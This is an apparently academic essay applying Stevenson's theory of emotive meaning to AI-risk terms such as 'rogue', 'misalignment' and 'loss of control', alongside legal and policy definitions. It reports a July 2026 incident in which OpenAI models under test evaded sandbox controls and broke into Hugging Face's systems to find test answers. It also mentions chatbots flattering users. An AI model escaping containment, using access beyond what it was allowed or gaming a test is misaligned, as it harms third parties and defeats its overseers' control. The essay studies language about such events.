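# Emotive and descriptive meaning in the public vocabulary of AI risk

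## The two parts of a word's meaning and the questions they raise about AI risk

Many of the words people use for the dangers of artificial intelligence have two parts to their meaning. The descriptive part determines what a word applies to and what a speaker asserts by applying it. The emotive part is the word's settled tendency to express or arouse a feeling or attitude. "Rogue AI", for example, refers to an AI system that acts outside the limits its makers set, and it also sounds menacing. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson developed this distinction for moral language in the 1930s and 1940s. It matters for AI because researchers, reporters and officials now describe the same systems and accidents in very different words. If a word's emotive meaning can vary independently of its descriptive meaning, a change of vocabulary might alarm or reassure the public without telling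 it anything new.

Descriptions of the same AI incident can vary widely in wording, as they did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport 2026) quotes a report in The Hill that some of OpenAI's agents "went rogue", alongside other alarmed coverage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well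 monitored". Sandboxing means running a program on an isolated computer so that it can't affect anything outside.

These descriptions differ partly because they cover different facts. Casper was talking about the test environment, which the company built, while OpenAI's sentence concerns what the models did inside and outside it. Both can be true, and OpenAI's account supports both, since the company calls the behavior misaligned and also promises more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring. "Rogue" seems to add a further claim, since, as Stokel-Walker notes, it suggests that the agent rebelled or became malicious. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word, saying that the agent had done its task, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted it so long as it meant only behavior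 far outside what OpenAI intended. But he added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task, so Woodward's description seems incomplete.

Suppose Woodward and Hobbhahn read every log and agreed on what the instructions allowed, what the agents did and how OpenAI had set up its network. One might still want to call the agents rogue while the other objected. They might only be using the word to describe different things, and could then settle the matter by defining it. Or they might share a definition but disagree about how alarmed people ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson called this second kind of conflict disagreement in attitude, and distinguished it from disagreement in belief, in which people hold views that cannot all be true.

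A word's "charge" is its emotive meaning, and its "referent" is the thing, event or class of events that it picks out. Referent and descriptive meaning are closely related, but two expressions can have the same referent and still give a reader different information, even apart from any difference in charge. "The July intrusion" and "the July attack" pick out one event, but a speaker who says "attack" also implies a hostile purpose, which "intrusion" leaves open. This complicates nearly every attempt to test a word's charge separately from its descriptive meaning.

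### Misalignment and loss of control

Roughly, misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer stop, correct or constrain an AI system. Researchers and governments dispute the exact definitions, but even these rough senses show that the terms refer to different things. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that an unaligned system might remain under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. For example, a model that pursues the wrong objective on a disconnected computer, where an engineer can switch it off at any moment, is misaligned but still under control.

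The vocabulary of alignment grew out of a worry that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960. In a passage quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he warned that people who use machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want. His warning already contains the ideas later called misalignment and loss of control, that a machine's purpose may not match ours and that we may be unable to step in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of a "value alignment problem" in a 2014 interview, as *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) records. "Loss of control" is an ordinary English phrase, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares its use in AI safety with its use in the engineering of safety-critical systems. The European Union's Code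 of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the EU's AI Act, now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess.

"Misalignment" sounds technical, and a mechanic can use it of a car's wheels. "Loss of control" combines a word for something bad with a word for something most people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who in 2022 challenged the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. Nyholm observed that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. If that is right, anyone who uses the phrase also judges what it describes, usually without arguing for the judgment. Only experiments can establish how strongly ordinary readers feel the emotive force of either term.

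### Four ways in which two wordings can differ

Any two wordings can have roughly the same referent or different ones, and roughly the same emotional charge or different ones, which gives four combinations.

| | Same charge | Different charge |
|---|---|---|
| Same referent | "AI alignment" and "value alignment", as names for one research problem | "The agent went rogue" and "the agent exceeded its instructions", about the July 2026 intrusion |
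| Different referent | "Loss of control" for one contained incident, and "loss of control" for a state from which nobody can recover | "Rogue AI" and "poorly isolated test environment" |

Writers often use "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably, according to *Large Language Model Alignment*, so swapping one for the other should barely change people's opinions. If an experiment found a large difference, researchers would have reason to doubt its method.

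The pair in the top right matters most. If "went rogue" and "exceeded its instructions" describe the same conduct by the same agent, and "went rogue" leaves readers more worried, the word's emotional charge may explain the difference, but so may a belief about the agent. Readers may take "rogue" to mean that the agent turned malicious, which, true or false, the plainer phrase doesn't imply. Attributing the effect to feeling alone requires ruling this out, for instance by asking readers what they think the agent was trying to do.

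In the bottom left, the words and their emotive meaning stay the same while the referent changes. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the July intrusion as the first real instance of a loss-of-control scenario. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of outside experts, uses that term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI did regain control: it stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A reader who knows the phrase from the expert review may feel the dread of an irreversible catastrophe about an accident that lasted days. But the smaller event may be evidence about the larger one, and using one phrase for both makes the connection easy to see.

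In the bottom right, both the descriptive and the emotive meaning change. If one group reads about a rogue AI and another about a poorly isolated test environment, any difference between the groups could come from the feeling, the facts or both. Stevenson also named the shifts that can happen to a single word. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps its emotive charge, while a quasi-definition changes only the charge.

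### Framing

Social scientists mostly study the effects of wording under the heading of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out over others. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, lists seven published definitions of a frame and finds that scholars use the term either for the words and images a speaker chooses or for the way a person understands a situation. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's choice shapes the listener's understanding.

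In equivalence framing, the alternative wordings are logically equal. The standard example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease likely to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. In this version, 72% preferred the certain program. A second group faced the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first program. In that group, 78% took the gamble.

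Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others. In Druckman's example, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker treats it as a question of free speech or of public safety. These are different considerations, so someone who changes their mind after hearing about public safety may have thought of a good reason. Druckman concludes from the wider evidence that citizens mostly use frames competently. A preference that flips between "200 saved" and "400 dead" is harder to defend, because nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

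An experiment that changes only a label is meant to test equivalence framing. The choice of wording can have a large effect. In American surveys of the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of respondents said they would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% said they would "forbid" it. Druckman accepts such wording effects as equivalence framing only where the researcher can show that the alternatives are equivalent. This is hard to show for the vocabulary of AI risk, because few of its terms have an exact synonym.

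Even wordings that are logically equal may convey different information. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, describes an objection by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that a speaker's choice between two equal wordings is itself informative. Someone who says that two-thirds of voters favor a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, probably likes the policy, and listeners can work this out. Similarly, readers who see "rogue" in a news report may infer that the reporter knows of some reason for alarm. Their worry would then come from an inference about the reporter rather than from the emotional force of the word. Using a dry term doesn't avoid the problem, because even apparently neutral definitions of AI pick out one feature of the technology as the important one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

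Researchers also study equivalence framing less often. Brugman reports from an earlier review with Christian Burgers that about one in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were equivalence frames, while the rest stressed different aspects of an issue. Most research on AI risk likewise consists of message experiments that compare different claims, so one group might read about lost jobs and another about human extinction. These experiments resemble real politics more closely, since politicians and journalists choose which aspects of an issue to stress. But because the texts differ in argument as well as wording, a change in a reader's opinion is weak evidence about the emotive charge of any one term.

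### Redirecting concern

Wording may also redirect concern, changing what people worry about or whom they hold responsible without changing how much they worry. This redirection takes two forms.

Concern can move from one harm to another. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, judged the evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible", and advised regulators with limited resources neither to dismiss the risk nor to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. The way people define AI might also shift their concern. Krafft and colleagues, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, found that policymakers more often define AI by human-like performance and researchers more often by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definitions could prime them to pay attention to future threats, but the difference in definitions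 alone cannot confirm this conjecture.

Concern can also shift from one responsible party to another, most obviously from a company to its machine. Anika Collier Navaroli argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) that anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities or motives to a machine, removes accountability for flaws that people designed into it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. Grammar partly supports this argument. In "the AI went rogue", the machine is the subject and the company does not appear, whereas in Booth's headline OpenAI loses control, and in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) it misses its chance to act.

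Readers do not necessarily draw the conclusion Navaroli and Higgins fear. Hobbhahn called the agent "definitely rogue" but said in the same interview that the company that built it was responsible for containing it. A survey that measures only how worried people are about AI would not detect a shift in blame, because a person can start blaming the model instead of the company without becoming more or less worried.

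### Separability and effect

The emotive and descriptive parts of a term's meaning raise two questions, and evidence that answers one does not answer the other. The first is whether the feeling a term carries can change while the term still describes the same thing. The second is whether such a change affects how the public or policymakers think.

Even if the two parts of a word's meaning can be separated, changing the word may have no effect on readers. Suppose everyone agreed that "exceeded its instructions" describes the same behavior as "went rogue" without the menace. Readers might still find both equally frightening, because they are frightened by the news that software broke into another company. Conversely, replacing "rogue" might change opinion a good deal by removing the suggestion of malice. Because that suggestion is part of what the word describes, the experiment would show that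 a description can change opinion, but would leave open whether the two parts can be separated.

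## Philosophers on whether emotive and descriptive meaning can be separated

Stevenson thought that a word's emotive meaning can change while its descriptive meaning stays the same, though this happens more easily with some words than others. Several later philosophers argued that nobody can grasp what a word such as "cruel" describes without also grasping the evaluation. The dispute has to be settled word by word, because a feeling that is easy to separate from "rogue" may be hard to separate from "loss of control".

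### Meaning as a tendency

The phrase "emotive meaning" comes from *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), in which C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards contrasted the use of words to state things with their use to express or arouse feelings. Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) names a passage of that book as the source of his ideas. But *Emotive meaning* (Satris 1987) points out that Stevenson altered the notion considerably, because he wanted to build a new theory of ethics on it and Ogden and Richards did not.

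Stevenson began with the purposes for which people speak. Someone who reports that hydrogen is the lightest known gas may only want to communicate a belief, while someone who swears after a cut usually has no such aim. Many remarks can serve either purpose. A man who tells a visiting neighbor that he has a lot of work may be passing on news or dropping a hint, and the sentence means the same in both cases. Stevenson therefore identified a word's meaning with the persistent tendencies it has for everyone who speaks the language, more or less regardless of the occasion, rather than with what a speaker is using it to do.

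Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) explains meaning by comparison with coffee. Coffee has the power to stimulate, though how much a cup stimulates a drinker depends on fatigue, digestion and nerves. Similarly, a word has a standing power to produce certain states of mind in hearers and to express them in speakers, even when its effect on a given day is very small. This power is descriptive meaning when the states are beliefs or other thoughts, and emotive meaning when they are feelings or attitudes. Emotive meaning builds up through the history of the word's use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stevenson's caution that the account was "half analysis, half analogy".

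In an example from the 1937 paper, a man calls Miss Jones, who is 59, an "old maid". He means no insult, but she thinks he is encouraging the others to despise her, and he might have done better to say "elderly spinster". Stevenson held that the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning.

Stevenson later softened the theory. According to Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism* (2015), he accepted a point made by the philosopher J. O. Urmson and stopped saying that ethical words tend to "evoke" an attitude in the hearer, saying instead that they invite one. Since hearers can decline an invitation, a headline with "rogue" in it might, on this later view, invite alarm from every reader but alarm few of them. An experiment that found no change in opinion would therefore not show that the word lacks emotive meaning.

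### Independent, dependent and quasi-dependent charge

Stevenson used "democracy" to show how a word's emotive or descriptive meaning could change without the other. The word may have become a term of praise in America because Americans favored the kind of government it describes. If some of them turned against certain aspects of democracy, they might keep using the word for the same institutions with less warmth, or they might keep the warmth and use the word only for the aspects they still liked. To estimate how much of the praise is independent of the description, Stevenson compared the word with a plain equivalent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the test, if "democracy" conveys more praise than "government where rule is by popular vote", the extra praise is independent of the description.

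Independent emotive meaning either exists without any descriptive meaning or survives changes in it. The meaning of "hooray" is almost entirely of this kind. Dependent emotive meaning changes when the descriptive meaning does, after a short lag. Curtis (2014), in the book review *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, gives "war" as an example of dependent emotive charge, since wars themselves arouse strong emotions. The negative charge of "beast" is independent, because little of it comes from the word's literal sense, "animal". Curtis adds that few if any words are purely one or the other.

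Stevenson's remaining class, quasi-dependent emotive meaning, depends on what a word brings to mind rather than what it strictly designates. Metaphors often have this kind of meaning. In a 2016 campaign speech, Donald Trump called South Korea an "economic behemoth", which strictly means only that it has a very large economy. *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2019) traces the phrase's sense of danger to the biblical monster Behemoth.

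People often can't tell whether a word designates something or merely suggests it. Stevenson thought ordinary language was frequently too imprecise to settle the question, and that it has an answer only when speakers agree on rules for the word, as scientists and mathematicians do. So there may be no fact yet about whether "rogue" designates malice or merely suggests it, and anyone who stipulates a definition is helping to create that fact.

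A word's class determines what it would take to change the feeling. If the charge is independent, a different word for the same thing is enough. If it is dependent, people have to feel differently about the thing itself, and a milder name will soon sound as bad as the old one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called this cycle the euphemism treadmill. If the charge is quasi-dependent, a speaker can keep the word and cancel the suggestion, for instance by saying that an agent went rogue without meaning to defy anyone.

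### Persuasive definitions and quasi-definitions

Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, examined how people exploit a word's emotive meaning by redefining the word, with "culture" as his main example. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from a French linguistics laboratory, presents a version in which two people discuss a mutual friend. A points to the friend's poor education, lack of literary references and unsubtle mind, and concludes that he is lacking in culture. B praises his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and concludes that he has a far deeper culture than many better-educated people. Both already admire culture. B replaces the word's vague descriptive meaning with a new and more precise one but keeps the admiration attached to the word, so that it now extends to the friend.

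Persuasive definition depends on what Stevenson called the inertia of emotive meaning, in which a word's emotional charge outlasts the description that gave rise to it. Some philosophers have thought the practice dishonest. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein 2022) quotes Richard Robinson, who called a persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie". But ICAR observes that A also relies on a definition, the traditional one, which excludes the friend as effectively as B's includes him.

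Legislators and officials can use the same technique. Pruś and Aberdein mention that George H. W. Bush introduced a definition of "wetlands" that excluded some wetlands and so allowed investors to develop them. A government that does this doesn't have to argue that wetlands are not worth protecting. Anyone who stretches "loss of control" to cover the July 2026 intrusion is also using a persuasive definition if the phrase still evokes the dread of an irreversible catastrophe.

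Quasi-definitions, which change only a word's emotive charge, matter most for whether anyone could make AI terms calmer or more alarming. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, give the example of using "blackguard" to praise someone by presenting the conduct it refers to as admirable. Pruś and Aberdein restate the contrast in terms from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished a word's reference (the thing it picks out), its sense (the way it presents that thing) and its tone. On their account, a quasi-definition changes only the tone. Their example, which defines cowardice as a reasonable act of protecting oneself or one's family, doesn't change the tone alone, because "reasonable" adds a judgment that most people who call an act cowardly would deny.

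*What we hide in words* (Macagno, 2013) quotes a cleaner example from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined a society that regards hard-working people as a nuisance. Hare thought its members would not start calling idle people "industrious" as a compliment, because the word's descriptive meaning is too firmly attached. They would still call hard workers industrious, but neutrally or as a criticism. The word's emotive meaning changes while its descriptive meaning stays the same, as Stevenson's theory allows. But the whole society in Hare's example already dislikes hard work, and the word's emotive meaning follows that opinion. The example doesn't show that anyone could change the opinion by starting with the word.

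Macagno and Walton discuss Trump's use of "politically correct", which seems to show a speaker changing a phrase's emotive meaning without changing its descriptive meaning. In the first Republican debate of the 2016 campaign, a moderator challenged him about offensive remarks he had made about women. He answered that neither he nor the country had time for total political correctness, and added that America was losing to China and Mexico. Macagno and Walton argue that by repeating the phrase in such contexts he gave it a stable negative emotive meaning. This overstates his role, because American conservatives had used the phrase as a term of abuse since about 1990. It's also doubtful that only the emotive meaning changed, because the contexts linked political correctness with hypocrisy, foolishness, time-wasting and cowardice, and a listener who accepts those links has acquired new beliefs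 about the people described.

Replacing the word doesn't avoid this difficulty. Pruś and Aberdein cite a type of definition, identified by the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Pawłowski, that replaces a term with one that has a more positive emotive charge. The example is "Harijans", or "people of God", in place of "pariahs". The new name is kinder, but it also implies something about God. Someone who replaces "rogue AI" with a less frightening term, or "misalignment" with a more frightening one, will likewise find it hard to avoid making a claim about AI systems.

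### The argument from thick terms

Emotivists, who hold that moral language mainly expresses and influences attitudes, tended to regard "brave" as an easy case for separating the two kinds of meaning. The encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics* describes descriptive and emotive meaning as easy to distinguish in the names of virtues and vices, and in pejoratives such as "geek". On this view, "brave" describes a person as facing danger and also praises that person. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and brutality "thick" because their application depends on what the world is like and they also give people reasons to act. Williams denied that these two functions belong to separable parts of the concept, as did John McDowell in his 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following".

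The word "cruel" illustrates their argument. If its meaning were a neutral description plus disapproval, a person could learn the description alone, with no idea why anyone disapproves, and still apply the word correctly to new cases. But it's hard to see what description this person would have learned. A dentist who drills a tooth causes pain and isn't being cruel. A parent who mocks a child's stammer may be, even without touching the child. Cutting short a hospital visit can be cruel to a lonely patient and kind to a tired one. No list of neutral features sorts these cases correctly. The cruel ones belong together because the point of the word is to mark out certain ways of hurting people as deserving condemnation, and a learner who missed that point couldn't extend the word to new cases. If so, the description can't be separated from the condemnation.

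This argument is about understanding an evaluation, which doesn't require sharing it. Williams allowed that an outside observer, such as an anthropologist, could follow a community's use of a thick term by imaginatively taking up its point of view without adopting it. A person might therefore apply "cruel" correctly and feel nothing, so the argument doesn't show that a thick term must always move people. It does cast doubt on whether such a term has a neutral synonym, and so on the comparison that Stevenson used to find out how much of a word's emotive meaning is independent.

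In a 1981 reply to McDowell, Simon Blackburn accepted that the things people condemn with a word may have no neutral feature in common, but denied that this counts against separating the description from the attitude. People laugh at many different things, which perhaps share nothing except that people find them funny, yet amusement is still a reaction. Similarly, he suggested, an attitude could pick out a class of actions that have nothing else in common and still be an attitude.

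This reply protects Stevenson's theory but has a drawback. If disapproval determines which acts count as cruel, a speaker who lost all sense of that disapproval would no longer know which acts to call cruel, and changing the word's emotive meaning would change what it refers to. On this view, philosophers can distinguish the two kinds of meaning in theory, but speakers can't change one without changing the other.

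Blackburn's book *Ruling Passions* (1998) adds a practical reason for separating emotive from descriptive meaning. He considers men who call women "cute" and who react to certain features of women with a particular mixture of attitudes. A critic wants to say that these men notice real features but respond to them badly. Someone who treats the features and the response as a single unit cannot make this criticism. Anyone who thinks that people react to ordinary software failures with too much fear, or too little, needs the same distinction to say so.

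Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the evaluation associated with a word like "lewd" is something people convey by using the word, not part of its meaning. "Lewd" means, roughly, sexually explicit in a way that crosses conventional boundaries. Speakers normally also convey that such conduct is bad, because people ordinarily use the word with that assumption in the background. Väyrynen's evidence comes from people who reject the evaluation. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display won't want to say that a cabaret show was lewd or that it was not lewd, since both answers seem to accept the standard. If the condemnation were part of what "lewd" asserts, the objector could simply deny that the show was lewd. Väyrynen also holds that a speaker can sometimes cancel the evaluation, which would be odd if the word's meaning guaranteed it.

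Väyrynen is closer to Stevenson than this suggests. Satris stresses that Stevenson gave the loose term "meaning" a special psychological definition. For Stevenson, a word's stable tendency to convey disapproval would count as emotive meaning even if linguists attributed it to how people use the word rather than to its meaning. Väyrynen's claim about cancelling is the important part of his account for the effect of AI terms on the public, because it implies that a writer could keep a charged word and disown its evaluation.

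### Pejoratives and expressives

Frege had already described a case in which emotive meaning seems to separate completely from descriptive meaning. In an 1897 manuscript on logic, he compared "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". Both sentences express the same thought and are true in the same circumstances, but the second also conveys contempt. Frege called such differences "colouring". Macagno and Walton also use "dog" and "cur" as an example of emotive charge that is independent of the thing referred to, unlike the charge of "peace", which comes from how people value peace.

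In *The Expressive Dimension* (2007), the linguist Christopher Potts gives tests for words of this kind, which he calls expressives. One of his examples is "that bastard Kresge". A speaker who says that the bastard isn't late for work denies that Kresge is late but still insults him. The insult also expresses the speaker's attitude at the moment of speaking, so the speaker can't sensibly add that Kresge was a bastard only yesterday, when he was late. Repeating an expressive strengthens it, as when someone has left the damn keys in the damn car, whereas repeating a description is redundant. Speakers are also seldom satisfied with a paraphrase in purely descriptive words.

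"Doomer" passes some of these tests. People use it, usually in mockery, for someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Asking "Is she a doomer?" or answering that she isn't still seems to mock people who hold that opinion. Someone who holds it may not want to answer either way, like Väyrynen's objector at the cabaret. The phrase "someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe" refers to roughly the same people without mocking them. Unlike "damn", "doomer" describes a person, so saying that someone isn't a doomer denies something about their beliefs.

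"Doomer" is probably the clearest case in the vocabulary of AI risk of a word whose emotive meaning can be separated from its descriptive meaning. Some people who expect a catastrophe now call themselves doomers. This is a quasi-definition in progress, because the word loses much of its contempt while its description stays the same. A critic who calls everyone who favors safety rules for AI a doomer does the opposite, keeping the contempt but applying it to more people. Even so, part of the contempt may rest on a belief that such people are gloomy by temperament and haven't reasoned their way to their view.

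### Charged words as compressed arguments

The philosopher Richard Brandt criticized Stevenson's theory in the *Philosophical Review* in 1950. Among other things, he objected to the idea of "blind" emotive meaning, a power to move people that does not work through their beliefs. If someone tells a friend that a plan is wrong and the friend drops it, the friend probably did so because they took the remark as a claim about the plan and believed it.

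Macagno similarly treats emotive words as "implicit and condensed arguments". On the account he shares with Walton, an emotive word condenses two inferences. Calling a man a terrorist first classifies him, on the ground that he has done certain things and that people who do those things are terrorists. The classification then supports a value judgment, since terrorists are bad and others ought to stop them. Hearers reach the conclusion so quickly that they may notice only the feeling. In *Inferential Patterns of Emotive Meaning*, Macagno calls this an automatic inference and stresses that it is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it.

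Macagno and Walton discuss an example from the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa, the American use of "quarantine" for the measures against Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. The word presented the action as a justified protective treatment, while "blockade" would have presented it as an act of war. An opponent could agree on what the ships were doing and still reject the classification, or accept the classification but deny that a danger to health was the right comparison. Identifying these points of dispute is an advantage over Stevenson's original theory, which attributes the soothing effect of "quarantine" to the word's history of use and gives nobody a premise to dispute.

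Curtis finds an older version of the idea in Jeremy Bentham, who complained of "question-begging epithets" that slip in praise or blame the speaker should have proved. Curtis also complains that writers on argument assume emotive language persuades people. He suggests that it may have little effect or even backfire. He points out that advertisers and propagandists have a motive to exaggerate its power, since they sell it, and he leaves the question of whether it persuades to experimental psychologists.

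The idea of a compressed argument fits words whose charge is dependent or quasi-dependent. It also lets us test whether that charge is separable, by removing a premise and seeing whether the feeling goes with it. But nobody seems to reason from premises to the contempt in Frege's "cur" or the irritation in Potts's "damn", so the charge of those words still looks independent.

### Testing "loss of control", "misalignment" and "rogue"

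Three tests come from this literature. A neutral paraphrase should refer to the same thing as the original term but lack its charge. An expressive charge should remain when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. An independent charge should persist after people give up the belief behind it. Here the tests rely on linguistic intuition, so experiments could overturn the resulting judgments about usage.

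"Loss of control" has a fairly good paraphrase in "people can no longer stop or correct the system", and the paraphrase is about as worrying as the original. An official who says that there was no loss of control reassures the audience, whereas denying a statement about "that bastard Kresge" leaves the insult in place. The audience may wonder why the official denied it, but a denial of any danger can have that effect. When a reporter asks whether a company lost control of its model, only the answer "yes" is alarming. The belief test gives the same result. An empire's loss of control over a colony is good news for the colonists, and readers who were sure that an AI system would do no harm on its own would have little reason to dread losing control of it.

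The emotive charge of "loss of control" therefore depends mostly on the phrase's descriptive meaning. A small part of it may not, and may come from the word "loss". The parents of a twenty-year-old can describe the same change as losing control of their child or as the child becoming independent, but only the first wording implies that the control was worth keeping. Nyholm questions this implication by doubting whether control is always good.

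The verdict would be wrong if readers accepted that an incident was brief and harmless but still found "loss of control" more alarming than the paraphrase. It would also be in doubt if reporters used the phrase for small, contained incidents for years and the dread never faded, because emotive meaning that depends on descriptive meaning should adjust to it after a short lag.

"Misalignment" has less emotive meaning to separate from its descriptive meaning. The paraphrase "the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend" is no less emotive. Neither "the model isn't misaligned" nor "is the model misaligned?" conveys any obvious feeling about the model. Most readers probably hear a technical term. Some specialists may react more strongly because they expect that a capable and badly misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. But a chatbot that flatters its users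 against its developers' wishes is also misaligned, so catastrophe isn't part of the rough definition. Any emotive charge the word has therefore seems to be quasi-dependent, and a specialist who stopped expecting a catastrophe should stop feeling it. If people with no opinion about AI catastrophes reacted more strongly to "misaligned" than to "mismatched", that would be evidence of an independent charge, perhaps from the prefix it shares with "misconduct".

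Whether the thick-term argument applies to "misalignment" depends on how people define the word. If a system is misaligned when its behavior departs from its developers' intentions, a learner with no views about good and bad could apply the word by comparing the behavior with the specification. If it is misaligned when it departs from human values, the learner has to judge which values count and what they require, so McDowell's argument applies. A model that refuses its developer's order to help with a fraud is misaligned by the first definition and arguably well aligned by the second.

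"Rogue" is the hardest of the three to paraphrase. "Exceeded its instructions" leaves out the suggestion of rebellion, and "deliberately defied its operators" turns that suggestion into an explicit claim. Neither is clearly a synonym, because competent speakers disagree about what "rogue" means, as Hobbhahn and Woodward did over OpenAI's agent.

Someone who says that an AI agent did not go rogue denies the accusation and removes most of the menace, but still assumes that an AI agent is the kind of thing that could rebel. In this case, what survives negation is a belief about machines rather than a feeling about them. Navaroli challenges that belief by complaining that AI can't really "go rogue". Like Väyrynen's objector, Navaroli rejects the question instead of answering no.

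The feeling that "rogue" evokes depends on what the surrounding words suggest. Sailors fear a rogue wave without imagining that the wave is disobedient, and a lovable rogue in a film is charming. This suggests that the word's emotional charge, as people apply it to AI, is quasi-dependent and rests mainly on the suggestion of a machine turning against its makers. This classification would be wrong if readers who believed that the agent had no motive to turn against its makers still found "went rogue" more frightening than a fair paraphrase, since the charge would then be independent. It would also be wrong if speakers refused to use the word wherever there was no defiance, since defiance would then be part of the word's descriptive meaning and the charge would be dependent.

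The thick-term argument may also partly apply to "rogue". Two agents might bypass the same restriction, one to correct a typing error and the other to copy passwords. If people call only the second rogue, their sense of danger is helping to determine what the word applies to. A successful campaign to make "rogue" sound harmless would then also change which agents people called rogue.

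## What "loss of control" and "misalignment" refer to in research and policy documents

A speaker can change a term's emotional charge without changing what it refers to only if that reference is settled. Rough definitions of "loss of control" and "misalignment" are enough to compare the feelings the terms arouse, but the definitions in laws, codes and expert reports conflict. Read literally, one definition of loss of control covers a shopping agent that buys something without permission, while another covers only situations from which people could recover at enormous cost or not at all.

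### "Loss of control" in laws, codes and reports

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), includes among these incidents the loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". It defines "deploy", "model weight" and even "property", but not "loss of control". The injury clause is the main limit on this item, so a model could escape its developer entirely without being covered if nobody was hurt.

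Elsewhere, SB 53 describes one form of "catastrophic risk" as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evading control requires the model to do something, whereas "loss of control" can be anyone's fault. For example, a company locked out of its own model by a software bug would have lost control of it even though the model had not evaded anything.

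A court might have to decide what the undefined phrase "loss of control" covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning", which can differ from the meaning experts use. In ordinary English, a driver who skids on ice has lost control of the car, even if they recover a second later.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice defines the risk of loss of control as that of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the definition requires neither harm nor permanence. Other parts of the chapter narrow it. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and signatories are to resolve doubts about the list of risks by considering how probable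 and how severe the harm is. The chapter treats irreversibility only as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, so a reversible loss of control may still qualify.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition of loss of control discussed here. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research, quote the definition, which includes any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or pursues goals "different from those intended by human designers or operators". Only the last item in the definition's list mentions harm to humanity. Under this definition, misalignment in its usual rough sense is already a loss of control, so the engineer with a misaligned model on a disconnected computer has lost control of it even though the engineer can still unplug the computer.

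The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". It distinguishes these scenarios from cases in which current systems behave in unintended ways. The previous edition's definition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether cases where recovery is difficult but possible would count. Under the new wording, they count if recovery would be extremely costly.

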